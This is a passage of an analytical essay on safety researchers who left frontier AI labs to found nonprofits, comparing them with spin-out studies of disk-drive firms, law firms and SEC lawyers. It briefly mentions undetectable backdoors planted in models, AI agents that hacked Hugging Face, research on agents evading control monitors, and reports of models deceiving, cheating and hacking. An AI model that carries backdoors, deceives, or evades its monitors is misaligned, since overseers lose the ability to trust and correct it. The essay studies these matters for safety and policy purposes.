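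Sarah Myers West, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, objects that the industry already relies too heavily on general benchmarks. She points out that regulators test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient rather than approving it as safe for everything. She wants evaluations designed for the different ways people use AI.

Sampura's own data support her. In the October study, showing people several possible answers raised their accuracy by more than 30 points on a test about bias and lowered it by 26 points on a fact-checking test in which the AI assistant couldn't search the web. On average, it made almost no difference. Separate scores for each task would help, but they wouldn't show whether a judge performs well in a hospital or a school.

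It's also unclear who decides what the right answer is. Jain and colleagues argued that people are right by definition about what people prefer. A reader replied in the discussion of the post by Bridgers and colleagues that people give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. This matters more for Sampura than it did for the original study, because Sampura also wants to judge cases such as cultural bias and unsafe conversations with children.

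Sampura has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. The money comes from Coefficient Giving, which also funds Resolution. Jain had asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, and it encouraged him to propose something more ambitious. According to its job advertisement *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, Sampura will have fewer than ten people and spend about $1 million a quarter on computing and human raters. Although Google is vastly richer, Jain expects to have more resources for this project outside the company.

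### Secrecy as a guessing game

Kalai worked on OpenAI's Safety Systems team. RESI's account of his departure is brief and mentions no dispute. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's head of safety left as the company merged safety into its research organization, but nothing on record connects this to Kalai's decision.

RESI argues that testing is essential for finding failures but can't show that an important kind of failure is absent. It wants researchers to specify a safety property in advance and build systems that provably have it under stated assumptions. Its model is cryptography, where people used to improvise codes and patch them after they were broken. Cryptographers then worked out what a secure code would have to achieve and built codes that achieved it.

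Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, took part in that change. In the 1980s she and Silvio Micali defined secrecy as a guessing game. An attacker chooses two messages, such as "yes" and "no". The defender tosses a coin to pick one and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which it was. The code is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

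Many codes fail immediately. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, so if "yes" always produces the same result, the attacker can encrypt "yes", compare it with the encrypted message and win every time. A secure code therefore has to use randomness.

Goldwasser and Micali built one that does. In a toy version, the receiver publishes two numbers, 77 (which is 7 × 11) and 6. To send "no", the sender picks a random number, squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. To send "yes", the sender also multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. If the random number is 2, "no" becomes 4 and "yes" becomes 24. If it is 3, they become 9 and 54.

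The receiver knows the factor 7, and square numbers that aren't multiples of 7 always leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. The numbers 4 and 9 leave 4 and 2, so they mean "no". The numbers 24 and 54 leave 3 and 5, so they mean "yes". In real use, the public number has hundreds of digits, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer tell the two kinds of message apart efficiently without the factors. The code is secure as long as that problem really is hard.

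Such assumptions can fail. RESI points out that the inventions of modern cryptography have withstood decades of attack, but on December 2, 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Goldwasser and Micali's definition would still be useful even if their code were broken, because cryptographers could look for another code that meets it. But secrets encrypted with the old code might be exposed. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade*, reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once AI breakthroughs mature. It could be even harder to recover from a failed assumption about superintelligent AI.

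### Whether "safe" can be defined

The guessing game works because it is obvious when the attacker has won. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether an AI has caused harm. The same chemistry lesson can help a student or a poisoner, some harms take years to appear, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A definition broad enough to cover all this may be too vague to use in a proof, while a narrower one may exclude a disaster that later happens.

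Even Goldwasser and Micali's definition was incomplete, because it covers secrecy but not tampering. In the toy code, anyone who intercepts the encrypted "no", 4, can multiply it by the public number 6 to get 24, which means "yes". An attacker could flip a vote this way without being able to read it, and the code would still meet the definition. Cryptographers were able to learn from this omission and later wrote stronger definitions that cover tampering too, but developers of superintelligence may not get the chance to learn from a similar one.

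RESI expects definitions and designs to develop together, and would count a proof that some goal is impossible as progress, because researchers would then know to restate the problem. It also plans to involve economists and lawyers. RESI's answer to whether this is fast enough is "It has to be". It hopes that AI tools will speed up the work and that partial results will be useful in current systems. That hope is reasonable for narrow properties, but there is little reason yet to expect a general definition of safety within a few years.

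### What Kalai brought from OpenAI

Kalai was already doing this kind of work at OpenAI. His SCAI conference biography, *Adam KALAI* (2025), lists machine learning theory, game theory and fairness among his subjects. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), he and three co-authors gave a mathematical account of why models state falsehoods confidently. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

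Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai and his co-authors proposed penalties for wrong answers, announced in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The researchers defined the failure, proved when to expect it and proposed scoring rules to discourage it, which is RESI's method on a small scale.

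*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), which Kalai wrote with Yael Tauman Kalai and Or Zamir, is closer to cryptography. Its method combines several models, some of which may be unsafe, without anyone needing to know which. The system tends to give an answer only if enough of the models could plausibly have produced it, and otherwise may decline. The paper proves a limit on the combined system's risk, based on the risk of its safest members. The proof works for any definition of an unsafe answer, so it doesn't require a general definition of "safe". But the method offers no protection if all the models are unsafe.

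Before Kalai joined them, RESI's other founders already had a strong argument against relying on tests. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a flaw in it that no efficient test of its answers will find. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan had not learned this at a frontier lab, and Kalai's years at OpenAI probably helped him more in choosing problems that matter for real models than in learning the limits of testing.

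### What they still need from the labs

Jain left DeepMind to continue with the method he had used there, after his colleagues had become less enthusiastic about it. Kalai could already do theory at OpenAI, but at RESI it is the main method, and his colleagues there have spent their careers on it. His move is a bigger change than Jain's from ordinary lab safety work, which depends mostly on experiments with current models. RESI is also harder to evaluate early, because Sampura's leaderboard could show within months that its judges don't work, while RESI may need years to find a good definition.

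Sampura experiments on the labs' models and wants the labs to use its judges in training, testing and monitoring, though it may try them with outside evaluators first. As an outsider, it can't see the internal workings of most frontier models, which might reveal when a model is wrong. For the part of the October study that needed this access, the researchers used a small Qwen model that anyone can download. None of their methods consistently beat the better of the person and the model there either, so the lack of access to frontier models may not have limited their results much yet.

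RESI uses frontier AI to suggest ideas, check proofs and turn theory into experiments. It plans to stay connected to the labs through visitors and speakers. It expects companies to adopt its designs if they make models easier to release without making them less useful, though a company might still reject a design that is safer but slower or more expensive. RESI also wants to influence regulation, and a precise definition would help because a regulator could require every company to meet it.

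## What the cases share, where they differ, and what research on other industries suggests

ARC, METR, the AI Futures Project, AVERI, Eleos, Resolution, Sampura and RESI all took in people from frontier labs, but they agree on little except that they need AI companies to cooperate.

The table labels the labs' four assumptions "timing", "experiments", "access" and "cooperation". It separates when superhuman AI will arrive from whether it is inevitable, because researchers who leave often accept that it is coming soon but doubt that it will come regardless of who builds it.

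| Organization and work | Who came, and their former role | Reason for leaving the lab | Known funders | Need for lab access | Lab assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: alignment theory | Paul Christiano, head of alignment research at OpenAI | To concentrate on theory | Coefficient Giving, in 2022 | Low | Keeps cooperation; drops experiments and access |
| METR: evaluations | Beth Barnes, alignment researcher at OpenAI; Joe Benton, manager of Anthropic's scalable oversight team; Josh Engels, Google DeepMind | Barnes: no full account; Benton: to let outsiders see more; Engels: concern about more capable systems | More than a dozen, none of them an AI company | Very high | Keeps experiments, access and cooperation; Benton keeps timing but disputes inevitability |
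| AI Futures Project: forecasts | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher at OpenAI | Thought OpenAI was unprepared for AGI | Survival and Flourishing Fund, one major individual donor | None of its own, but it uses METR's findings | Keeps timing; disputes inevitability; drops experiments, access and cooperation |
| AVERI: standards for audits | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness at OpenAI | To publish more freely and be less biased | Various donors, including AI company employees | Low now, but its proposed audits need a lot | Keeps timing, access and cooperation |
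| Eleos: AI welfare | Rosie Campbell, head of Policy Frontiers at OpenAI | Saw no place left for her kind of policy research | Unconfirmed | Unclear, but it seeks close ties | Keeps cooperation; does not rely on timing |
| Resolution: theory and experiments | Geoffrey Irving, research leader at Google DeepMind, then at UK AISI | To advise government | Coefficient Giving | Low, mainly for research tools | Keeps timing and cooperation; disputes inevitability, experiments and access |
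| Sampura: human-AI judges | Rishub Jain, safety researcher at Google DeepMind | To pursue a method his colleagues doubted | Coefficient Giving | Low so far | Keeps experiments and cooperation; drops access; softens timing |
| RESI: mathematical definitions of safety | Adam Tauman Kalai, Safety Systems researcher at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Low | Keeps cooperation; disputes experiments; drops access |

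### Which assumptions survive the move

Only METR and AVERI hold that their work needs frontier access. Both want to check what companies do in private, and nobody can audit Anthropic's internal records without seeing them, so the belief follows from the kind of work they do. Five of the other six organizations work without frontier access. If years at a lab had simply taught people that important work needs access, they should hold that belief whatever they went on to study.

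The use of experiments follows a similar pattern. METR and Sampura rely on them, while ARC, Resolution and RESI chose problems that experiments on today's models can't settle. Four of the eight organizations have a leader who came straight from OpenAI and wanted something OpenAI was not set up to provide, so it isn't surprising that these organizations dropped some of OpenAI's practices.

Seven of the eight do still believe they need to cooperate with the labs. They may have learned this at the labs, but it is also partly true. The companies own the models, so a better training method has no effect until a company adopts it or a government requires it to. AVERI and RESI have both routes in mind. The exception is the AI Futures Project, which addresses the public, even though Kokotajlo had the same employer as Brundage and Campbell.

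Kokotajlo, Benton and Irving, who came from three different labs, have all publicly rejected the idea that the technology's arrival is inevitable. One would expect them to agree on this even if leaving had changed nobody's mind, because someone who thinks the technology will arrive on the same date regardless has a good reason to stay at the most careful company, and so is less likely to leave.

### Know-how, reputation and contacts

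Sampura is the clearest example of technical know-how, because Jain left DeepMind with a research question, a method and results. The founders' announcement, *Sampura Research*, describes human-AI complementarity as an agenda they had "pioneered for the past several years" and wanted to pursue at a scale they couldn't reach inside a larger lab. An outsider could have read the published paper but would not have known which variations the team had already tried. But know-how doesn't guarantee that the method works, and the later studies found little benefit outside fact-checking.

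The same announcement suggests that researchers don't leave a lab with a common set of beliefs. Jain and his co-founder think people will have strengths that complement AI "for many years to come". Irving, who also worked at DeepMind, expects full superintelligence in two or three years. If Irving is right, Sampura's judges may not be useful for long.

Resolution is the best example of reputation helping with funders. It won its grant of up to $160 million when it had almost no record of its own. Irving's years at DeepMind and OpenAI must account for some of the funders' trust, but there's no way to say how much, because he came from a senior government post and his co-founders had established records at Timaeus and UK AISI. RESI appeals to a different sort of reputation. Its fundraising page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, leads with its founders' record of turning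 murky concepts into precise definitions "in cryptography and other fields", which most of them earned at universities.

METR's informal testing for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022, the year Barnes left OpenAI, is the clearest case of contacts inside labs mattering. Contacts probably matter less now that several companies have standing arrangements with evaluators. But an organization that wants something new from a lab is in a position more like METR's in 2022. Sampura, for example, hopes to get its judges into a lab's training runs.

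The assumption about access is the only one for which there is good testimony about how someone came to hold it and then gave it up. That testimony is Irving's, in *Reflections on AISI*. But he also writes there that the government institute's work can be good sometimes because it is part of the government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organization full of talented people. Either could therefore have contributed to his change of mind.

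METR is the clearest example of a belief about cooperation, and Sampura of a belief about experiments, but there is no comparable testimony that either belief came from a lab. Kokotajlo is the clearest example of a belief about timing, but he held it before OpenAI hired him.

### Leavers are not typical lab staff

Many of these researchers left because of a disagreement, so judging the effect of lab experience from their cases is risky.

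Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom 80 believe that important work needs frontier access and 20 don't. Over a few years, 5% of the believers and 40% of the doubters leave for nonprofits. Eight of the 12 leavers are then doubters, compared with 20 of the original 100 researchers. Nobody in this example changed their mind, but someone who interviewed only the leavers might conclude that working at a lab makes people doubt the need for frontier access.

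The numbers are invented, but the known careers of the Superalignment researchers suggest the same pattern. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI for another lab. People who share his view about access are missing from the table because they chose to work at labs. The table therefore probably understates how common the lab assumptions are among lab safety staff and overstates how easily people give them up.

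Selection also affects the signs of strength. Starting a nonprofit means persuading a funder, recruiting colleagues and giving up a large salary or equity. Someone who can do that might have built a good organization without ever working at OpenAI. The labs also hire selectively, so Christiano and Irving were presumably excellent researchers before they arrived. To separate what the labs taught them from what they already had, one would need to compare them with similar people whom the labs turned down or who never applied, and nobody has made that comparison.

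Benton was at ARC and Redwood Research before Anthropic, so his belief that outsiders should see more could have come from any of the three.

### The same premises without the lab

Redwood Research and Apollo Research share much of METR's outlook, though they did not start as projects of former lab staff. Both experiment on existing models and work with the companies that make them. Redwood's work on controlling untrustworthy AI would not seem very urgent to someone who thought powerful AI was many decades away.

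Redwood was also one of two main organizations that OpenAI brought in to analyze the breach after AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Lab contacts might explain this access, but a company in trouble had reason to want people who had spent years studying how AI agents evade control, wherever they had worked before.

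When UK AISI began studying control, no developer had control defenses in place, so researchers had to simulate them, with one team defending and another attacking. *Reflections on AISI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that review what their AI agents have done. It doesn't say whether the outside research persuaded them to do so, but it shows that people could do useful work on a defense before any lab had one they could access.

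The timing premise is older than the labs. MIRI, which started more than 20 years ago, describes itself as the first organization to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem. It treated superintelligence as potentially the most catastrophic event of the century before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That forecast is looser than Irving's two or three years, but it shows that a nonprofit could expect superhuman AI without getting the idea from a lab. MIRI must also have had some influence on the labs, since people like Evan Hubinger left it to join them.

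LawZero, a nonprofit that the academic Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is less closely connected to the people around METR. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* quotes Bengio as saying he started it in response to evidence that frontier models were already deceiving, cheating and hacking. He, too, based his argument on experiments on current models, and much of that evidence was public.

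Given these examples, a shared premise is weak evidence that a founder brought it from a lab. If METR and Redwood both rely on experiments, and only METR's founder came from OpenAI, then OpenAI isn't needed to explain that reliance. Strengths are also weak evidence of a lab's influence, since Redwood's work for OpenAI shows that an organization can earn a lab's trust without a founder from one.

The comparison is imperfect, however. Redwood and METR have exchanged staff and worked side by side, and lab employees and nonprofit researchers in their field read the same forums and often know one another, so Redwood could have absorbed a lab's assumptions secondhand. Redwood and Apollo may also have benefited from METR's early pilots, which got companies used to having outsiders test their models. If so, Barnes's contacts helped organizations she had nothing to do with, and comparing METR with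 Redwood would miss that part of the benefit.

### More money for everyone

These organizations also developed during a funding boom. When Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety work more than a decade ago, the field was so small that a shortage of talent limited what it could do, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS.

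Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records that in November 2022 the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $1.25 million over two years for ARC. The unconditional part of Resolution's 2026 grant was more than 80 times as large, although ARC's Christiano was at least as well known in the field as Irving. Resolution is a bigger and more expensive project. Both organizations had a founder with lab experience, so that experience can't explain the difference in funding.

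Resolution said 2026 was the time for an ambitious alignment nonprofit because AI had become able to help with theoretical research and AI safety funding was scaling up. Neither reason is related to where Irving used to work.

Groups whose founders didn't come from the labs also received large sums. Redwood received a single $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Semafor, more than three times the roughly $11 million for Sampura. LawZero started with $30 million. Former lab researchers may still have an advantage in raising money, particularly for a new organization. To find out, one would have to compare proposals of similar size and quality from the same year. Coefficient Giving could do this from its own files, including the applications it rejected.

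Governments and companies also wanted more evaluations as models became more dangerous. METR would probably have been busier in 2026 than in 2022 no matter who ran it.

### What disk-drive founders took with them

Researchers who study ordinary companies have more cases. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) follows the disk-drive industry from 1977 to 1997. Among the new entrants were 40 spin-outs, defined in the paper as companies whose founders had worked for an existing disk-drive maker the year before. The paper compares them with subsidiaries and joint ventures of existing makers, companies from other industries, and startups with no link to the industry.

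They measured technical know-how by how much data a company's best drives could store per square inch, relative to the best drive of the same size on the market. A company with the best drive in every size it made scored 1, and one whose drives held 60% as much per square inch scored 0.6. They also recorded how often a company was among the first to sell a new size of drive.

Spin-outs inherited some of their parent companies' technical know-how and some of their ability to pioneer. The effect on technical know-how was small. If one parent scored 0.2 higher than another in the year before the founders left, its spin-out tended to score about 0.03 higher over the following years. The difference in pioneering was large. A third of the spin-outs from pioneering companies became pioneers, compared with 6.8% of those from other companies. Spin-outs also survived at a higher rate than any other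 type of entrant.

The study is most useful for explaining why people leave. Companies that were strong in either technology or getting new products to market produced more spin-outs, but strength in both reduced the effect. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to engineers leaving in frustration when their employer has a good idea and won't use it. Seagate and Miniscribe, for example, had developed a 3.5-inch drive but decided against selling it, and dissatisfied employees founded Conner Peripherals.

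Jain's story is similar. DeepMind published his results, and his colleagues then lost interest. Campbell's and Brundage's stories are also similar, because OpenAI had paid for policy research that it later had less room for. These cases suggest that a lab's neglected projects are a better guide than its main agenda to what departing researchers will do.

The study also found that spin-outs knew more than companies that could have gained experience only through hiring, which it attributes to founders being better placed to spread what they know. If that is right, Christiano should have shaped ARC more than Benton can shape METR. But the study didn't track individual hires, so it did not test this explanation directly.

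These findings are hard to apply to nonprofits for several reasons. Disk-drive spin-outs made the same product as their parents, so one measure works for both. All but 4 of the 40 started with technical know-how at least as high as their parents'. No alignment nonprofit trains a frontier model, and no common measure compares ARC's theory with OpenAI's products. Survival also means something different for a nonprofit, because a patient donor can keep it going for years even if it produces nothing useful, whereas a disk-drive company needs customers to buy its drives.

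Agarwal and colleagues couldn't examine the founders' individual abilities in detail either. The best companies may have hired the best engineers, who would have founded good companies anyway. Even with 40 spin-outs and detailed product data, it is hard to tell inheritance from selection, and the table above has only eight organizations.

### Habits that travel whether or not they help

The disk-drive study covers know-how but not bad assumptions, which are the other half of the question. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) comes closer to addressing them. It covers 513 Silicon Valley law firms with at least two lawyers, from 1946 to 1996. In 137 of them, at least one founder had worked at another Silicon Valley firm within the previous three years. Phillips used annual legal directories to trace who had left which firm, at what rank, and how long the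 new firm lasted.

In their first six years, law firms whose founders came from another local firm had a failure rate about 38% lower than firms whose founders had no local experience, after adjusting for size, the founders' ages and other differences. After that, they had no clear advantage. A lab veteran's advantage might fade in the same way, since models change much faster than law practice.

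Founders brought problems from their old firms as well as advantages. New firms were about twice as likely to fail in a given year if their founders' previous firm had recently failed. Firms started by former name partners, the partners a firm is named after, generally did best, but they did worse the larger the founder's previous firm had been. Founders who had been more junior did better if they came from a large firm.

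Phillips suggests that senior lawyers had absorbed routines that suited a big firm but not a small one. Former name partners' new firms also resembled their old ones more closely in the areas of law they practiced and in the number of junior lawyers per partner. Phillips concludes that people pass on routines whether or not the routines are useful.

If the same is true of AI, the most senior people who leave should be the most likely to bring a lab's habits with them. That would be a concern for most of the organizations in the table, since Christiano, Brundage, Irving and Benton all held senior posts. The evidence so far is mixed. Irving was one of the most senior, yet his organization disputes more lab assumptions than most. But it's hard to compare him with junior researchers, because they seldom announce their moves.

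Phillips also found that firms whose founders came from more than one local firm failed more often, possibly because the founders had to reconcile different ways of working. There were only 19 such firms, and the result was statistically weak. Resolution will test the opposite view. It has brought together people from UK AISI, Timaeus and MIRI's tradition on the theory that they will learn from one another.

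In the law firm study, Phillips expected the approach to work less well when the new organization is very different in kind from the old one, as when a manager leaves a factory to start a consulting firm. A nonprofit evaluator differs from an AI company at least that much. It has donors instead of customers and publishes reports instead of selling a model, so many of a lab's routines would be useless to it. Phillips also inferred the transfer of routines from which firms failed and how similar they looked, without observing the routines themselves.

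A law firm's failure rate rose about fourfold right after someone left to found a new firm, then slowly fell. Phillips warned that this might not apply to large organizations, and it plainly doesn't apply to OpenAI. The risk is more realistic for Timaeus, which lost several leaders to Resolution at once.

If new firms copy old ones, and the copies survive better, firms across an industry become more alike. Phillips thought branch offices of firms from other cities might bring in more variety. By the same reasoning, an alignment field full of lab veterans could try fewer ideas even if each of their organizations is good, and groups like LawZero would be valuable partly because their founders come from outside the labs.

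### Lawyers who came to the SEC from private firms

METR's recruits also resemble people who move between an industry and its regulator. Critics of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have long worried that its enforcement lawyers go easy on companies to please future employers, or sympathize with an industry they used to work in. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014 manuscript, published 2015) traces the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007.

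About 31% of the SEC lawyers in the study left for private law firms. The researchers measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. If lawyers were currying favor with future employers, those who later left for law firms should have been less tough than their colleagues. In cases with damages, the SEC collected more when these lawyers were involved, and there was no difference on the other two measures.

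SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialize in defending clients against the agency were tougher still. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm on this measure, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages and were 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. Such firms probably want to hire people who have shown they can win. But on some measures, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington or later joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

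Benton and Engels moved in the opposite direction, from the industry to the people who check it. deHaan and colleagues had less data on this kind of move, 195 lawyer-case pairings, and found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. This is mildly reassuring about METR's hiring, but a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Those lawyers had also come from firms that represent many companies, and they weren't judging their own former employer, as Benton would be if he assessed Anthropic.

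The findings about future jobs don't apply well here either. A defense firm benefits from hiring a formidable SEC lawyer because that lawyer will defend its clients against the SEC. But a METR evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic is examining a prospective employer, and it's much less obvious that harsh criticism would help the evaluator get hired.

SEC lawyers also have the legal power to take a company to court without its consent, whereas METR depends on an invitation that Anthropic can withdraw. The study covers only cases in which the SEC had filed charges, so it can't detect a lawyer who let a company off by never bringing a case. An evaluator could be lenient in the same way, by not asking an awkward question, and nobody outside would know. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) reviewed the research on SEC staff who leave for the private sector and considered it inconclusive.

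The worry about lab assumptions is that people may sincerely share the industry's view, which is different from doing it the favors discussed above. An article in ProMarket calls this "cultural capture" and looks for signs of it in the jobs that SEC enforcement staff held before and after working there. Of the lawyers it identified in the enforcement division in 2015, none had left to do traditional work for investors who sue companies. Only five of those identified in 2019 had ever done such work, and none of the division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had. Honest officials who have never worked for such investors may still find a company's explanations more natural than an investor's.

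A similar count for METR, AVERI and the other evaluators could use staff pages and professional profiles to show how many of their assessors had worked for an AI company and how many had worked for people with a complaint against one. The second group would be smaller than at the SEC, because investors' lawyers are an established profession and people harmed by AI have nothing comparable yet.
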